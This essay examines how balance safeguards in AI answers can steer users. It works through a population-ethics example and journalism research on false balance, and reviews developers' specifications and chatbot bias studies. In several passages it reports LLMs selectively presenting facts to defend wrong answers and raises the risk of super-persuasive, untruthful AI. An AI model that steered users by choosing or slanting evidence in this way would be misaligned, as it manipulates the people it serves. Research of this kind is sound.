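# How balance-oriented safeguards in AI systems can themselves steer users

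## What balance safeguards are and how they can steer

A balance safeguard is any feature that makes an AI answer include opposing considerations, so that one side alone does not sway the user. It may be an instruction in the prompt, a behavior that a developer trains into the model, or a separate program that adds an objection to whatever the model writes. Designers have a practical reason to want one, because language models argue well. The newsletter article *Believe Me* describes an experiment in which AI systems changed more minds than members of the public, professional fundraisers and elite debaters did. People caught up only when the researchers limited the systems to human-length answers at human speed.

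Every balance safeguard requires someone or something to decide which objection appears, how long and how forceful it is, and whether a reply follows it. Each choice can shift the user's opinion while the answer still looks balanced. Steering is a change in the user's belief that results from the safeguard's discretionary choices, intended or not, while the existing arguments stay the same.

### Four common forms

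Suppose a user asks whether it is wrong to eat meat, and the assistant argues that it is, because farming makes animals suffer for a small pleasure.

The simplest safeguard adds an objection after an argument. For example, an AI system might follow an argument against eating meat with "One objection is that animals on good farms have lives worth living, and would not exist if nobody ate them." This is meant to keep readers from mistaking a fluent one-sided case for the whole debate.

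A both-sides answer gives each position its own paragraph and declines to pick one: "Critics of meat-eating point to the suffering. Defenders hold that animals lack the moral standing of persons." Designers use it to keep the model from taking sides where people disagree about values. It risks false balance, presenting two sides as comparably supported when the evidence or informed opinion clearly favours one. It can also do little to help someone think. For *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (2024), researchers interviewed 21 professional philosophers, who found the models of the time too neutral, detached, servile and incurious to help with critical thinking. Those models are long out of date, but designers can still give a model the same manner on purpose.

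A devil's advocate argues against whatever position has been put forward, for example by asking, "You seem convinced by the suffering. Would you say the same of an animal that felt nothing?" It is usually meant to reduce over-reliance, which is accepting an AI's recommendation when it is wrong. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) describes a system in which a language model argued against either an AI's recommendation or a group's majority opinion. According to *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025), people saw such an advocate as a useful collaborator for deciding how much to trust the recommendation.

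An AI that plays devil's advocate can push people away from good advice as well as bad, rather than just making them more careful. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared an AI that gave recommendations with one that only supplied analysis and one that played devil's advocate. The devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, the rejection of correct advice, and it did so whether the AI performed well or badly.

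The remaining form shows supporting and opposing explanations, such as "For: the animals suffer" next to "Against: the animals would otherwise never have lived". Si and colleagues tested this on fact-checking in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), showing users ChatGPT's cases for and against the same claim side by side. These users judged claims more accurately than users who saw a single explanation when that explanation was wrong, but somewhat less accurately when it was right. They did not do significantly better than users who only read retrieved passages. The most common reason users gave (41.8%) was that one explanation was more convincing than the other. Comparing explanations this way is sensible, but it means that whatever makes one more convincing also helps determine the user's verdict.

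### Why philosophical argument is the hard case

Si and colleagues could tell when their users had gone wrong, because factual claims can be looked up. A user who comes to accept a philosophical thesis can seldom check it. For example, no experiment shows whether the world is worse for lacking a happy person who might have existed. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith compares philosophy with forecasting and political argument, which are also hard to check. Forecasters can at least grade their older or shorter-range forecasts, but Carlsmith sees no feedback of that kind in philosophy, especially in ethics. Learning where opinion has settled does not establish that the opinion is true.

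Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written for years about the philosophical side of AI safety, makes a similar point in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* by comparing philosophy to drawing hands. Early image generators drew hands with six fingers or two thumbs. Anyone can see that such a hand is wrong, so developers get quick feedback and can collect more photographs until the fault goes away. Philosophy shares much of what made hands difficult, including little good training data and plenty of unhelpful text under the same label, but it lacks the obvious errors, quick feedback and supply of further examples that made hands fixable. In the discussion under the essay, Dai worries that models might seem to improve at philosophy without really improving, or while improving less than it appears, and that people who had come to trust them would be hard to dissuade.

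The obvious way to train a model makes this more likely. A developer who wants better philosophy asks professional philosophers to grade the model's arguments, and the model learns to write what they grade highly. This does harm only when the persuasive arguments aren't the sound ones, because the training then favours persuasion and the developer has no answer key to check against. Formal proof helps only with questions that can be stated formally.

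In an earlier essay, *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), Dai hoped for an AI that could distinguish good arguments from merely persuasive ones, but thought this would require understanding philosophical reasoning as well as we understand mathematical reasoning. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, was less worried. He expected the people overseeing such systems to care about getting philosophy right, and he expected a system that deferred to them to be careful not to corrupt their values. Dai doubted that caution would be enough, since a person can want to avoid a risk without knowing how.

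*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* starts from two claims: AI will become far more persuasive than any human within our lifetimes, and problems in training make it plausible that such systems will not be reliably truthful. If both are right, finding an argument compelling is weaker evidence for its conclusion than it used to be, because a false conclusion could have come with an equally compelling argument. Philosophers call this an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is true. For example, someone who sees a wall that looks red and then learns that a red lamp is shining on it can no longer rely on how the wall looks, though it may still be red.

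Adding an objection might correct a one-sided answer if the objection came from another source. When the same system chooses and words the objection, any doubt about its case for the thesis applies to the objection too. A reader who finds the objection weak cannot tell whether the thesis is strong or the system chose a poor objection.

Readers of philosophy ordinarily rely on a text's source, because an expert's authorship is some reason to think the view worth attention. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher whom Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) quotes at length, calls this evidence about evidence. He also observes that an author's phrasing and hidden presuppositions can "slip gently into my brain". A machine-written objection lacks the expert's implicit assurance that it is worth raising, but its phrasing can still influence readers in this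 way.

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog takes a more hopeful view, granting that philosophical answers are generally unverifiable but arguing that people recognise good philosophy more easily than they produce it. For example, it takes less skill to see that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit was doing excellent work than to do work as good. The blogger bases a training scheme on this idea, in which philosophers grade AIs and the improved AIs grade their successors. The idea also applies to balance safeguards, because a user may recognise a strong objection they could never have invented. But the assistant has to show it to them, since being able to recognise a good objection doesn't help a user notice that one is missing.

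### A running example

Suppose an assistant defends the total view in population ethics, the part of moral philosophy about choices that affect who is born, how many people there are and how well they live. On the total view, one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total wellbeing. An outcome can therefore improve because existing people live better or because additional people live good lives. The assistant argues that a life worth living is a good thing, and that more of a good thing makes the world better. Its safeguard then requires it to raise an objection, and it has three to choose from.

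Objection A is the Repugnant Conclusion, which Parfit raised and which remains the most prominent objection to the total view. The total view ranks a world in which everyone has a wonderful life below one with a vastly larger population whose lives have only slightly more good in them than bad, as long as the larger population has more wellbeing in total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* explains that the principle allows a large enough gain in quantity to make up for any loss in quality. Many people cannot accept that. The survey article *Population Ethics* covers several replies from defenders of the total view, for instance that human intuition copes badly with enormous numbers and that people whose lives are barely worth living still have reason to be glad of them.

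Objection B is that never coming into existence wrongs no one. When a couple decides against having a child, there is no child who misses out. Philosophers with person-affecting views build on this idea, holding that an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone. Many of them conclude that creating a happy person does not in itself improve the world. Objection A concerns how the total view adds up good lives, while B is that adding a good life is not an improvement in the first place.

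Objection C, that wellbeing is hard to measure, is true but a poor reason to reject the total view in particular. The formulas in *Population Ethics* show that the view's main rivals need wellbeing levels too. The average view ranks outcomes by average wellbeing. Critical-level theories count a life as an improvement only if its wellbeing exceeds some threshold. Variable-value theories start from average wellbeing and give each extra person less weight as the population grows.

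### Steering as a comparison

To test for steering, researchers can show three similar groups of readers versions of the assistant's answer that differ only in which objection they include, A, B or C. The argument for the total view is the same word for word, and philosophers know all three objections throughout. If the readers who saw C end up more confident in the total view than those who saw A, the difference is steering. Researchers can test any other setting of the safeguard the same way, by changing only that setting and checking whether readers' beliefs change while the thesis, the case for it and the stock of existing arguments stay fixed. A shift caused by a newly discovered argument does not count as steering.

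No setting is neutral under this definition, because leaving the objection out is also a choice. A difference between the groups therefore shows that the choice matters, but not that anyone is at fault. Judging one setting worse than another requires a further standard, such as what readers would believe after reading good versions of all three objections.

Choosing which information to show people can steer them even when all of it is true. One participant in the discussion of *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* suspects that persuasion seldom needs lies, because highlighting some evidence and ignoring the rest is enough. *From Text to Trust* (2025) offers experimental support for part of this suspicion. In the study, an algorithm chose which machine-written analyses to show people who were predicting incomes and criminal reoffending. Its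 choices nudged them towards more accurate decisions and more appropriate reliance on the AI. The predictions had right answers, so the researchers could confirm that the nudge helped. No such check exists when a designer uses the same method to influence someone's overall view.

Sometimes steering is deliberate. An operator who wants users to accept the total view can tell the assistant to raise only C, and every answer will still include an objection. McKenna, in *Sophistry on Steroids?*, fears that persuasive AI will let a few powerful actors dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the set of arguments people draw on to discuss moral and political issues. Controlling which objections users see would be an inconspicuous way to do that.

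Habits learned in training are probably the more common cause. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024), researchers gave language models problems paired with wrong answers and asked them only to explain the answers. Over 60% of the explanations for commonsense problems presented facts or evidence selectively, and over 90% of those for inference problems involved some reframing. When a model with habits like these has to defend the total view and then object to it, it may well choose an objection that doesn't weaken its defence.

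A safeguard can also steer users by accident. The assistant in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) showed a supporting explanation to users whose trust in it was low and a counter-explanation to users whose trust was high. For each question, it generated ten lines of reasoning, recommended the majority answer, and took the counter-explanation from a line that had reached the other answer. If all ten agreed, it had no counter-explanation to show, so whether a trusting user saw one depended partly on chance.

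An operator's instruction, a habit of the model or a random draw could each produce the same text ending in objection C. The user can't see which one did, and will tend to form the same belief in each case. The cause still matters to anyone trying to fix the problem, because random draws tend to cancel out over many users, while a habit or an instruction pushes them all the same way. An operator who steers on purpose may also work around an audit.

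### The choices in order

Designers and auditors face the choices in roughly the order below. The choices interact, so a page on C may help the reader less than two clear sentences on A.

| Choice | What someone has to settle | In the defence of the total view |
|---|---|---|
| Room | How much of the answer the opposing side gets | One closing line, or as many paragraphs as the defence |
| Selection | Which objection appears | A, B or C |
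| Strength | How well the answer puts the objection | A with both worlds described, or a remark that "some find the view counterintuitive" |
| Reply | Whether a rebuttal follows, and who has the last word | A and then the point about enormous numbers, or A left standing |
| Presentation | How fair the answer looks | "To be fair to both sides" above a lopsided text |
| Fit to the user | Whether different users get different objections | B for a user who already doubts that we owe future people anything, C for everyone else |
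| Source | Who produces the objection | The same assistant, a second AI or a human philosopher |
| Audit | How anyone checks the result | Comparing C with an independent list of known objections |

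## What journalism found about giving unequal sides equal room

Newspapers had to decide how much room to give each side of a dispute long before AI developers did, and English-language newsrooms largely settled on balance. The political communication scholar Robert Entman described it as a duty to present legitimate spokespersons for the conflicting sides and give both "roughly equal attention". As McAllister, Daly and colleagues recount in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (2021), balance and objectivity developed as journalism became a profession and set itself apart from the partisan press. Balance also helps reporters on deadline, who often have neither the time nor the training to check a scientific claim but can still run the story by quoting someone who disputes it. The communication researchers Dunwoody and Peters therefore called balance "a surrogate for validity checks".

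The norm suits political disputes, where there is often no agreed answer for a reporter to find. On a factual question with lopsided evidence, it produces false balance, because readers wrongly conclude that informed people are split. Equal room can also tilt an even dispute. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, point out that a new or complicated idea takes longer to explain than a familiar one, so equal time helps whoever has the simpler message. In the population ethics example, objection C (wellbeing is hard to measure) takes one sentence to explain, while objection B takes a paragraph to explain to a newcomer.

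### How common false balance was

Boykoff and Boykoff studied coverage of global warming from 1988 to 2002 in four leading American newspapers, including the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. They sampled roughly every sixth news story, 636 out of 3,543, and excluded opinion pieces and letters. They then coded how each story treated the claim that humans contribute to the warming, on which the UN's climate panel had reported strong scientific agreement. The 340 stories that dealt with this claim divided as follows:

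| How the story treated human causes | Share of stories |
|---|---|
| Only the case that humans contribute | 5.88% |
| Both views, with the emphasis on human causes | 35.29% |
| Both views, with roughly equal attention | 52.65% |
| Both views, with the emphasis on doubt | 6.18% |

Boykoff and Boykoff considered the second group closest to the science, so they objected to the proportion of space newspapers gave sceptics, not to quoting them at all.

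In 1988 and 1989 most stories had stressed human causes. The even split became common from 1990. The science had not become less certain, but a small group of sceptical scientists and spokespeople had become prominent, and government officials had overtaken scientists as the papers' most-cited sources. Outsiders who know that a story has to quote an opponent can exploit the norm by supplying one, and some planned to. In 1998 the press obtained a leaked industry proposal to recruit scientists who shared the industry's view of the climate and train them in public relations, with a media budget of $600,000. The planners meant to judge their success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science.

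A second measure covered what to do about the warming. Of 367 relevant stories, 78.20% gave roughly equal attention to courses of action ranging from cautious and voluntary to urgent and mandatory. Boykoff and Boykoff counted this as bias too, because they believed the scientific community agreed that mandatory action was needed immediately. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) accepts that they found a real problem in how journalists described the science, but objects that they conflated what the science says with what ought to be done. The objection seems right, because whether to impose mandatory cuts depends partly on how to weigh present costs against future harm, and climate scientists have no special authority on that. The 52.65% from the first measure is therefore much better evidence of false balance than the 78.20%.

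Other researchers still cite the 2004 study as if it described current reporting, so McAllister and colleagues checked whether it does. They sampled 4,856 articles that 17 newspapers in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published between 2005 and 2019. Of the 2,662 that dealt with the causes of climate change, 90% reflected the scientific consensus, just under 6% gave a false balance, and about 4% denied or played down the human role. The accurate share fell to 82% in 2010, after hackers released climate researchers' emails from the University of East Anglia, and peaked at 96% in 2015. It was lowest, at 71% to 73%, in three conservative papers, Canada's *National Post*, Australia's *Daily Telegraph* and Britain's *Daily Mail*. In the older American sample, the share comparable to the overall 90% is 41%, adding its first two groups together, though the comparison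 is rough because the newer sample included letters and editorials and covered more countries.

A 2020 study by Wetts seems to contradict this. She compared press releases with coverage in three American newspapers and found that releases opposing climate action got about twice as much coverage as releases calling for it. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that she saw no meaningful improvement in recent years and suspects that old norms of objectivity are responsible. Both results can be true, because McAllister and colleagues judged what each article said about the causes of climate change, while Wetts counted whose press releases were covered, and a newspaper can describe the causes correctly in every article and still give one side more than its share of attention.

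### What balance does to readers

Content analysis shows what newspapers print, but experiments are needed to learn how readers interpret it. Early experiments gave mixed results. Dixon, Clarke and colleagues found that balanced articles about vaccines and autism made readers think experts were less certain and less united. But Jensen and Hurley gave people pairs of news articles on scientific controversies and found that disagreement between the articles raised perceived uncertainty on one issue and lowered it on another.

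The psychologist Derek Koehler ran a harder test in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016). He told every participant exactly how expert opinion was divided, then checked whether a comment from each side still had an effect. Since participants already had the numbers, they could learn almost nothing more from the comments about how many experts held each view.

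His first three experiments used film reviews. American participants recruited online estimated the overall scores, from 0 to 100, that ten unnamed films had received on a review website. Critics had agreed that five of the films were good and had disagreed about the other five, which were mediocre. One group saw only a table of the number of positive, mixed and negative reviews for each film. Another group also read an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative, labelled as such.

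The excerpts made people distinguish less sharply between the good films and the mediocre ones. Koehler reports differences of 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 in experiments that kept 184, 275 and 281 people after exclusions. These figures are Cohen's d, the gap between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations, where 0.2 conventionally counts as small and 0.5 as medium. The largest difference came from the experiment that required participants to rate, and therefore read, each excerpt first. In that experiment, the good films averaged 84 with the excerpts and 89 without, while the mediocre films averaged about 54 either way. Those who had read the opposing excerpts also thought that critics disagreed more across the whole set of films.

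The fourth experiment (393 people) used real answers from a panel of economists at leading American universities. Each participant saw one of four statements. The panel largely agreed that a carbon tax is a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel-economy rules (93% agreed, 2% disagreed) and that surge pricing for taxis benefits consumers (86% and 4%). It was divided on whether automation has held down American wages (40% and 24%) and whether a higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs (38% and 36%). All participants saw the percentages, and about half also read a short comment from one economist who agreed and one who disagreed. Some of the dissent was mild, as when the economist who disagreed about surge pricing conceded that it was "probably a good policy".

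Participants then rated how much the panel agreed, estimated the chance that two randomly chosen members would share an opinion, and predicted how many of 20 further economists would accept the statement. On the two consensus statements, people who read the comments perceived clearly less agreement than people who saw only the percentages. On the two divided statements, the comments made little difference. This difference in the comments' effect was small, explaining 2.8% of the variation that other factors in the analysis left over. It held for the first two questions separately but not for the prediction about 20 more economists. Readers of the comments also distinguished less sharply between the consensus and divided statements when asked whether experts agreed enough to guide government policy. Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance* reported that about one-third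 fewer people saw a consensus, but Koehler measured average ratings, not how many people saw one.

The order of the comments affected one measure, support for using the panel's view as a guide to policy. On a five-point scale, that support averaged 3.25 when the economist who agreed with the statement came first and 2.87 when the dissenter did. Putting the percentages before or after the comments made no detectable difference.

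Koehler mostly measured beliefs about what experts think, which can change without people's own opinions changing. Imundo and Rapp (2021) measured both in three experiments on climate change. Participants read contrarian statements either alone or paired with a mainstream view. The contrarian statements lowered perceived expert consensus in both cases, whether or not their source had any expertise, so adding the mainstream view was not enough to correct the false impression. In Northwestern University's account of the research, Rapp says that seeing both sides also seemed to make people less likely to believe that climate change was worth worrying about. He suggests that some of them prefer the more comforting of the two positions.

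The psychologist van der Linden, quoted in PsyPost's *New evidence for the gateway misbelief model*, holds that learning of a strong scientific consensus changes people's own beliefs, which in turn predict their support for action. But Rode and colleagues (2021) report that while messages about consensus reliably raise perceived consensus, only some experiments find any effect on belief in global warming or support for action. Giving unequal sides equal room probably distorts people's picture of expert opinion more than it changes their own views.

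### Why two voices look like two camps

One of Koehler's four possible explanations is that people fail to allow for how the evidence in front of them was chosen. In an older experiment, participants watched an interview with a sadistic prison guard and then thought worse of prison guards in general, even when they knew the researchers had picked him for his cruelty. Similarly, a reader who knows a newspaper went looking for a dissenter may still treat the dissenter as typical.

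Hearing two voices may also lead readers to divide the possibilities into two categories, and people who do this tend to shift towards giving each half the weight. Rapp illustrates this by comparing climate coverage to a patient hearing from one doctor in favour of surgery and one against, when 99 out of 100 would recommend it. Alternatively, the clash may leave readers generally unsure and push their estimates towards the middle. A fourth possible explanation is dilution, in which uninformative material weakens the effect of informative material. Koehler thinks this less likely, because two typical reviews that agreed did not make the films harder to tell apart in the way that two opposed ones did.

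The experiments don't show which of the first three is at work, and several may be. Individual cases and comments are well known to influence people more than statistics do, which strengthens all three effects. An economist's plain explanation of why the tax would fail can therefore sway readers more than a table showing 93%.

Even a careful audience can be misled this way. The philosophy article *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance* describes a 2018 broadcast on BBC Radio Cambridgeshire. The station invited the Green Party campaigner Rupert Read to debate "Is climate change real?" with a man who denied it. Read refused, and the station went ahead with another guest. Most listeners cannot assess climate data themselves, so they have to go by who disagrees with whom, and a respected broadcaster would not normally stage a debate about something settled. Concluding that the matter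 was still open was a mistake, but it could be a reasonable one given the evidence listeners had.

### Due weight and how well it works

The principle of due weight gives each side room in proportion to its support among informed people or in the evidence, rather than equal room. Weight-of-evidence reporting, a related practice, keeps both sides in the story and also tells the audience where most experts stand. Dunwoody, who argued for it, asked reporters to find out what most experts think and report that, not to judge the truth themselves.

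The BBC adopted both ideas. Its editorial guidelines call for "due weight to events, opinion and main strands of argument". After a 2011 review suggested that some of its science coverage was falsely balanced, the BBC began workshops for reporters. In 2014 its governing body, the BBC Trust, told it to establish where scientific agreement lies and "make that clear to audiences". As vanden Heuvel reports in *The Distorting Reality of ‘False Balance’ in the Media*, the Trust concluded that not all viewpoints on a subject like climate change have the same scientific substance.

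The rules did not prevent the Cambridgeshire debate four years later, or another lapse during the 2019 election campaign, when the Conservatives claimed to be building 40 new hospitals. The BBC concluded on its fact-checking page that they were not. Its main television bulletin left out that conclusion and presented only the prime minister's claim and the opposition leader's rebuttal, so only people who went to the website learned it. Two lapses cannot show how often the rules fail, but the second shows that the BBC could check a claim and still fall back on balance where most people would see it.

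Experiments provide more evidence about the separate techniques. In Imundo and Rapp's study, participants who read a weight-of-evidence statement after the contrarian arguments showed no drop in perceived consensus or in their own belief, and some measures rose. Koehler compared percentages plus comments with percentages alone, and found that exact percentages failed to protect readers. Both results can hold, because a consensus statement can do more good than a contrarian comment does harm, even if the comment still reduces the benefit. How the consensus is presented may also matter. Dixon and colleagues found that figures on the vaccine question did more to protect people's own beliefs when shown with a photograph of scientists who held the majority view.

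Changing the number of speakers has worked less well. For *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (2020), Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch showed 887 people, mostly German students, a mock television discussion about vaccination against an invented disease. Either three advocates of vaccination faced three deniers, or five advocates faced one. The deniers damaged support for vaccination in all three experiments, and outnumbering them did not reliably help, even though about four in five participants in the two larger experiments correctly recalled how many advocates had taken part. In the last experiment every guest spoke, but the researchers divided the same arguments among them, so the deniers' share of the argument did not change. Giving the weaker case less airtime might therefore still help.

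Reading a short text explaining false balance before the discussion reduced the damage. In both experiments that used the text, it protected participants' intention to get vaccinated and their confidence in the vaccine, but it protected their general attitude in only one. The effects were small, accounting for roughly 2% to 4% of the remaining variation where they appeared. Viewers had to judge for themselves whether the discussion was an example of false balance, because the text didn't specify.

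### Dissent that turns out to be right

Due weight gives editors a reason to shrink or drop minority views, which are sometimes right. In the 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, while Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that a bacterium usually caused them. Marshall and Warren later won a Nobel Prize for this work, but an editor who weighed opinions by their support among specialists would have given them very little room at first.

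The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Journalistic Balancing Act?*, an advocacy group's response to Boykoff and Boykoff, called their argument a case for censorship. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. makes a more careful version of the complaint in *Climate Journalism Is Broken*. He argues that the idea of balance as bias began as a response to excessive attention for climate sceptics and gradually expanded to cover any view outside a preferred narrative, so that ordinary disagreement among experts disappeared from the news. He cites research by Perga and colleagues on 51,230 climate papers from 2020. Only about 9% got any media coverage, and the most-covered papers were weighted heavily towards global projections for the end of the century, with less attention going to work on economics, energy and technology. These figures show that the selection was narrow but not that worries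 about false balance caused it, and Pielke himself lists other causes, such as shrinking newsrooms and reliance on university press releases.

Defenders of due weight reply that it still leaves room for minority views. Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate misinformation, describes weight-of-evidence reporting as acknowledging several sides and saying which one the evidence supports. Under this approach, news stories would have presented Marshall and Warren as two researchers whom most specialists did not yet believe, and would have given them more space as their evidence persuaded colleagues. Scientists settle such disputes in journals and laboratories, which stay open to dissenters regardless of news coverage.

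This is a better answer to the charge of censorship than to the worry about error. Due weight will still undervalue a correct minority until specialists accept its view, and someone has to decide who counts as a specialist. Equal room, though, treats the many minorities who are wrong as generously as the few who are right. When readers cannot check a claim, accurately labeling it as a minority view seems better than giving it equal room or omitting it, because they learn that the view exists and how much support it has among specialists.

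### From newspapers to AI answers

Reporters turned to balance when they couldn't check a claim, and an assistant answering philosophical questions is in that position most of the time. Philosophers are divided over the total view, so giving each side one paragraph doesn't seriously misrepresent the state of opinion. Koehler's results for divided statements suggest that readers would come away with roughly the right impression. The same format would mislead readers on whether the total view implies the Repugnant Conclusion, because nearly all of the view's defenders and critics accept that it does. A designer therefore has to look at the particular claim, since a disputed subject can contain settled points.

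A newspaper's habits reach its own readers, and rival papers have different habits. In the sample that McAllister and colleagues studied, accuracy ranged from 71% in the worst paper to 97% in the best. But a widely used model can apply one habit to a very large number of conversations on every subject. In Koehler's film experiment, people who saw opposed reviews for film after film came to think that critics disagreed in general. Someone who gets two sides to every question from the same assistant might likewise come to think that experts disagree in general.

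Unlike a newspaper reader, a user can ask how many philosophers hold a view, or whether the second paragraph represents a serious position. This helps only people who think to ask, and the answer comes from the same system that wrote the two paragraphs.

With an assistant, it is also harder to see who made the choice. Newspapers have named editors and the BBC publishes its guidelines, but operators usually hide their instructions to an assistant. Boykoff and Boykoff could count stories in newspaper archives years later, whereas conversations with an assistant are mostly private. News stories also tend to name the people they quote, so a listener in Cambridgeshire could have looked up the man who denied climate change. When an assistant writes that "critics disagree", the user cannot tell whether that means half the field or a handful of people.

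## Deciding how much room each side gets in an AI answer

Before choosing an objection, a designer has to decide whether the question is lopsided or open. A question is lopsided if the evidence or informed opinion clearly favours one answer, and open if informed people disagree substantially or nobody has enough evidence to answer it.

Treating a lopsided question as open produces false balance. The opposite error, false settlement, is presenting an open question as though it had an agreed answer. An assistant makes this error if it says only that the total view is correct. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced false settlement by giving a custom version of ChatGPT ten fringe physics papers to treat as authoritative. It then answered "yes" to a question about a constant of nature that the physicists answered with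 "we don't know yet".

False settlement is usually harder for a user to notice because the answer gives no sign of the missing side, whereas false balance shows both positions and lets the user ask how much support each has. But developers have a commercial reason to drift towards false balance. When Andrew Hall and his co-authors prompted models to take a neutral stance, users rated the answers less biased and better, and were more willing to use the model, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. One of those answers concerned the death penalty, on which Americans are divided. A developer who trains a model on such ratings could end up with the same format on questions where people aren't divided.

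### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company's models should behave. Under the October 2025 version, they should answer factual questions from reliable evidence. On moral questions they should generally give context without taking a stance, but they should call violations of fundamental rights, such as slavery, wrong. When a topic has several significant views, they should present the strongest arguments for each and "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support", which is close to the BBC's due weight. When there is no valid opposing view, they should answer plainly and avoid "false neutrality".

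The examples are easy to sort. The model should just say yes when asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, and give a paragraph to each side when asked whether to raise taxes on the wealthy. These are only defaults, since a user can request a one-sided argument and a developer can instruct the model to take a side. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know when a developer has done this. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated the document in August 2026 to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters when a question takes a fringe claim for granted.

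In harder cases the model has to decide which views are significant and whether an opposing one is valid. How widely a view is accepted also may not match the evidence for it, as happened with the two researchers who blamed stomach ulcers on a bacterium, and the October text does not specify whose acceptance counts. Much of philosophy fits none of the categories well. For example, whether an external world exists is neither a moral question nor a matter of taste, and it can't be looked up in a reliable source.

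OpenAI's own test for political bias depends on the same judgement. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) counts one-sided coverage as a fault only "where multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". A language model grades the responses using instructions and sample answers that OpenAI wrote. Someone therefore has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate before the test can detect that one is missing.

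Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, makes a similar distinction. Under it, Claude should give balanced information on contested political questions and be factually accurate on sensitive ones. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany, a law professor, welcomes the document's openness but objects that its section on Anthropic's more specific guidelines is brief and abstract, with only a few broad examples. Outsiders therefore learn little about how the company would classify a borderline question. Claude uses the constitution to write training conversations and rank possible responses, according to Anthropic's *Claude new constitution*. If Claude mistakes an open question for a settled one while doing this, later versions could learn the mistake.

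Models interpret such rules differently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three leading models judged whether answers complied with a specification, and they agreed only moderately. Models also don't always follow the rules. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026), Guo and Wolfe tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts and found compliance rates from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. Those rates cover every part of the Model Spec, so they don't measure how often a model misjudges whether a question is open.

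### Whether sceptical users push models into false balance

A model might classify a question correctly and then change its answer because the user sounds doubtful. This would be sycophancy, the tendency to shape answers to what the user seems to want or believe. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) looked for it in three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B), using questions about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Some prompts concerned an established finding, and others presented a common myth as the user's own belief. Cheon kept each question the same while varying the user's attitude from neutral to strongly sceptical, and collected 135,000 answers to single questions.

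A judging model's ratings on a 0-to-3 scale hardly changed, so Cheon mainly counted phrases that asserted the consensus, hedged, or presented two sides as equal. None of the models shifted towards false balance. On climate change, Llama's rate of consensus-asserting language nearly tripled when users were strongly sceptical. Qwen's rate rose by less than half as much, and Mistral's barely moved. A change in phrase counts may reflect a change of tone rather than position, so Cheon also had a judge compare Llama's answers in pairs. The judge found the answer to the sceptic firmer in 63.6% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

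Mistral's answers may have stayed steady because the model barely registered the user's doubt, rather than because it resisted it. Cheon trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether the user had been neutral or strongly sceptical. The classifiers were right every time for Llama and Qwen but at most 72% of the time for Mistral.

The results were different in longer conversations. Over five turns of growing scepticism about climate change, ending in open conspiracy theory, Llama's average assertiveness fell only from 2.63 to 2.54, but it asserted established facts less firmly (down 0.38) and corrected myths more firmly (up 0.50). Qwen's average fell by 0.22, and Mistral's rose. Llama's response to scepticism also depended on the subject. On single questions, scepticism strengthened its rebuttals of climate myths but slightly weakened its rebuttals of vaccine myths.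 Qwen behaved much the same on both subjects.

These results are weak evidence about the assistants most people use, which run on far larger and newer models, and the five-turn test used fairly few questions. They are still a good reason to test a safeguard on several subjects and over whole conversations, because all three models would have passed a test of single questions about the climate.

### How a word limit can remove a side

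In 2026 *The Washington Post* put political questions to leading chatbots and classified each answer as presenting left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only the left-leaning side in 80% of its answers, while Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 43% and gave both sides in the other 57%. Even Grok 4.3, which Elon Musk has promoted as an alternative to "woke" chatbots, gave only the left-leaning side more often than only the right-leaning one.

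The *Post* had told the models to answer in no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade reading level. A replication got similar results with those instructions and then removed them in stages. Language models scored the replication's answers, and the main scoring model matched the newspaper's labels in 178 of 180 cases.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning side only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning side only |
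|---|---|---|
| The *Post*'s own test | 80% | 43.3% |
| Replication with the same instructions | About the same | 38.0% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Without the instructions or the fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

Removing the word limit cut Claude's one-sided answers by more than half. For GPT-5.5, the word limit mattered less than the remaining instructions. One of these was not to give "the essay" a title, and the replication's author suspects that the word "essay" prompted the models to argue for one side, though the differences were within the margin of error.

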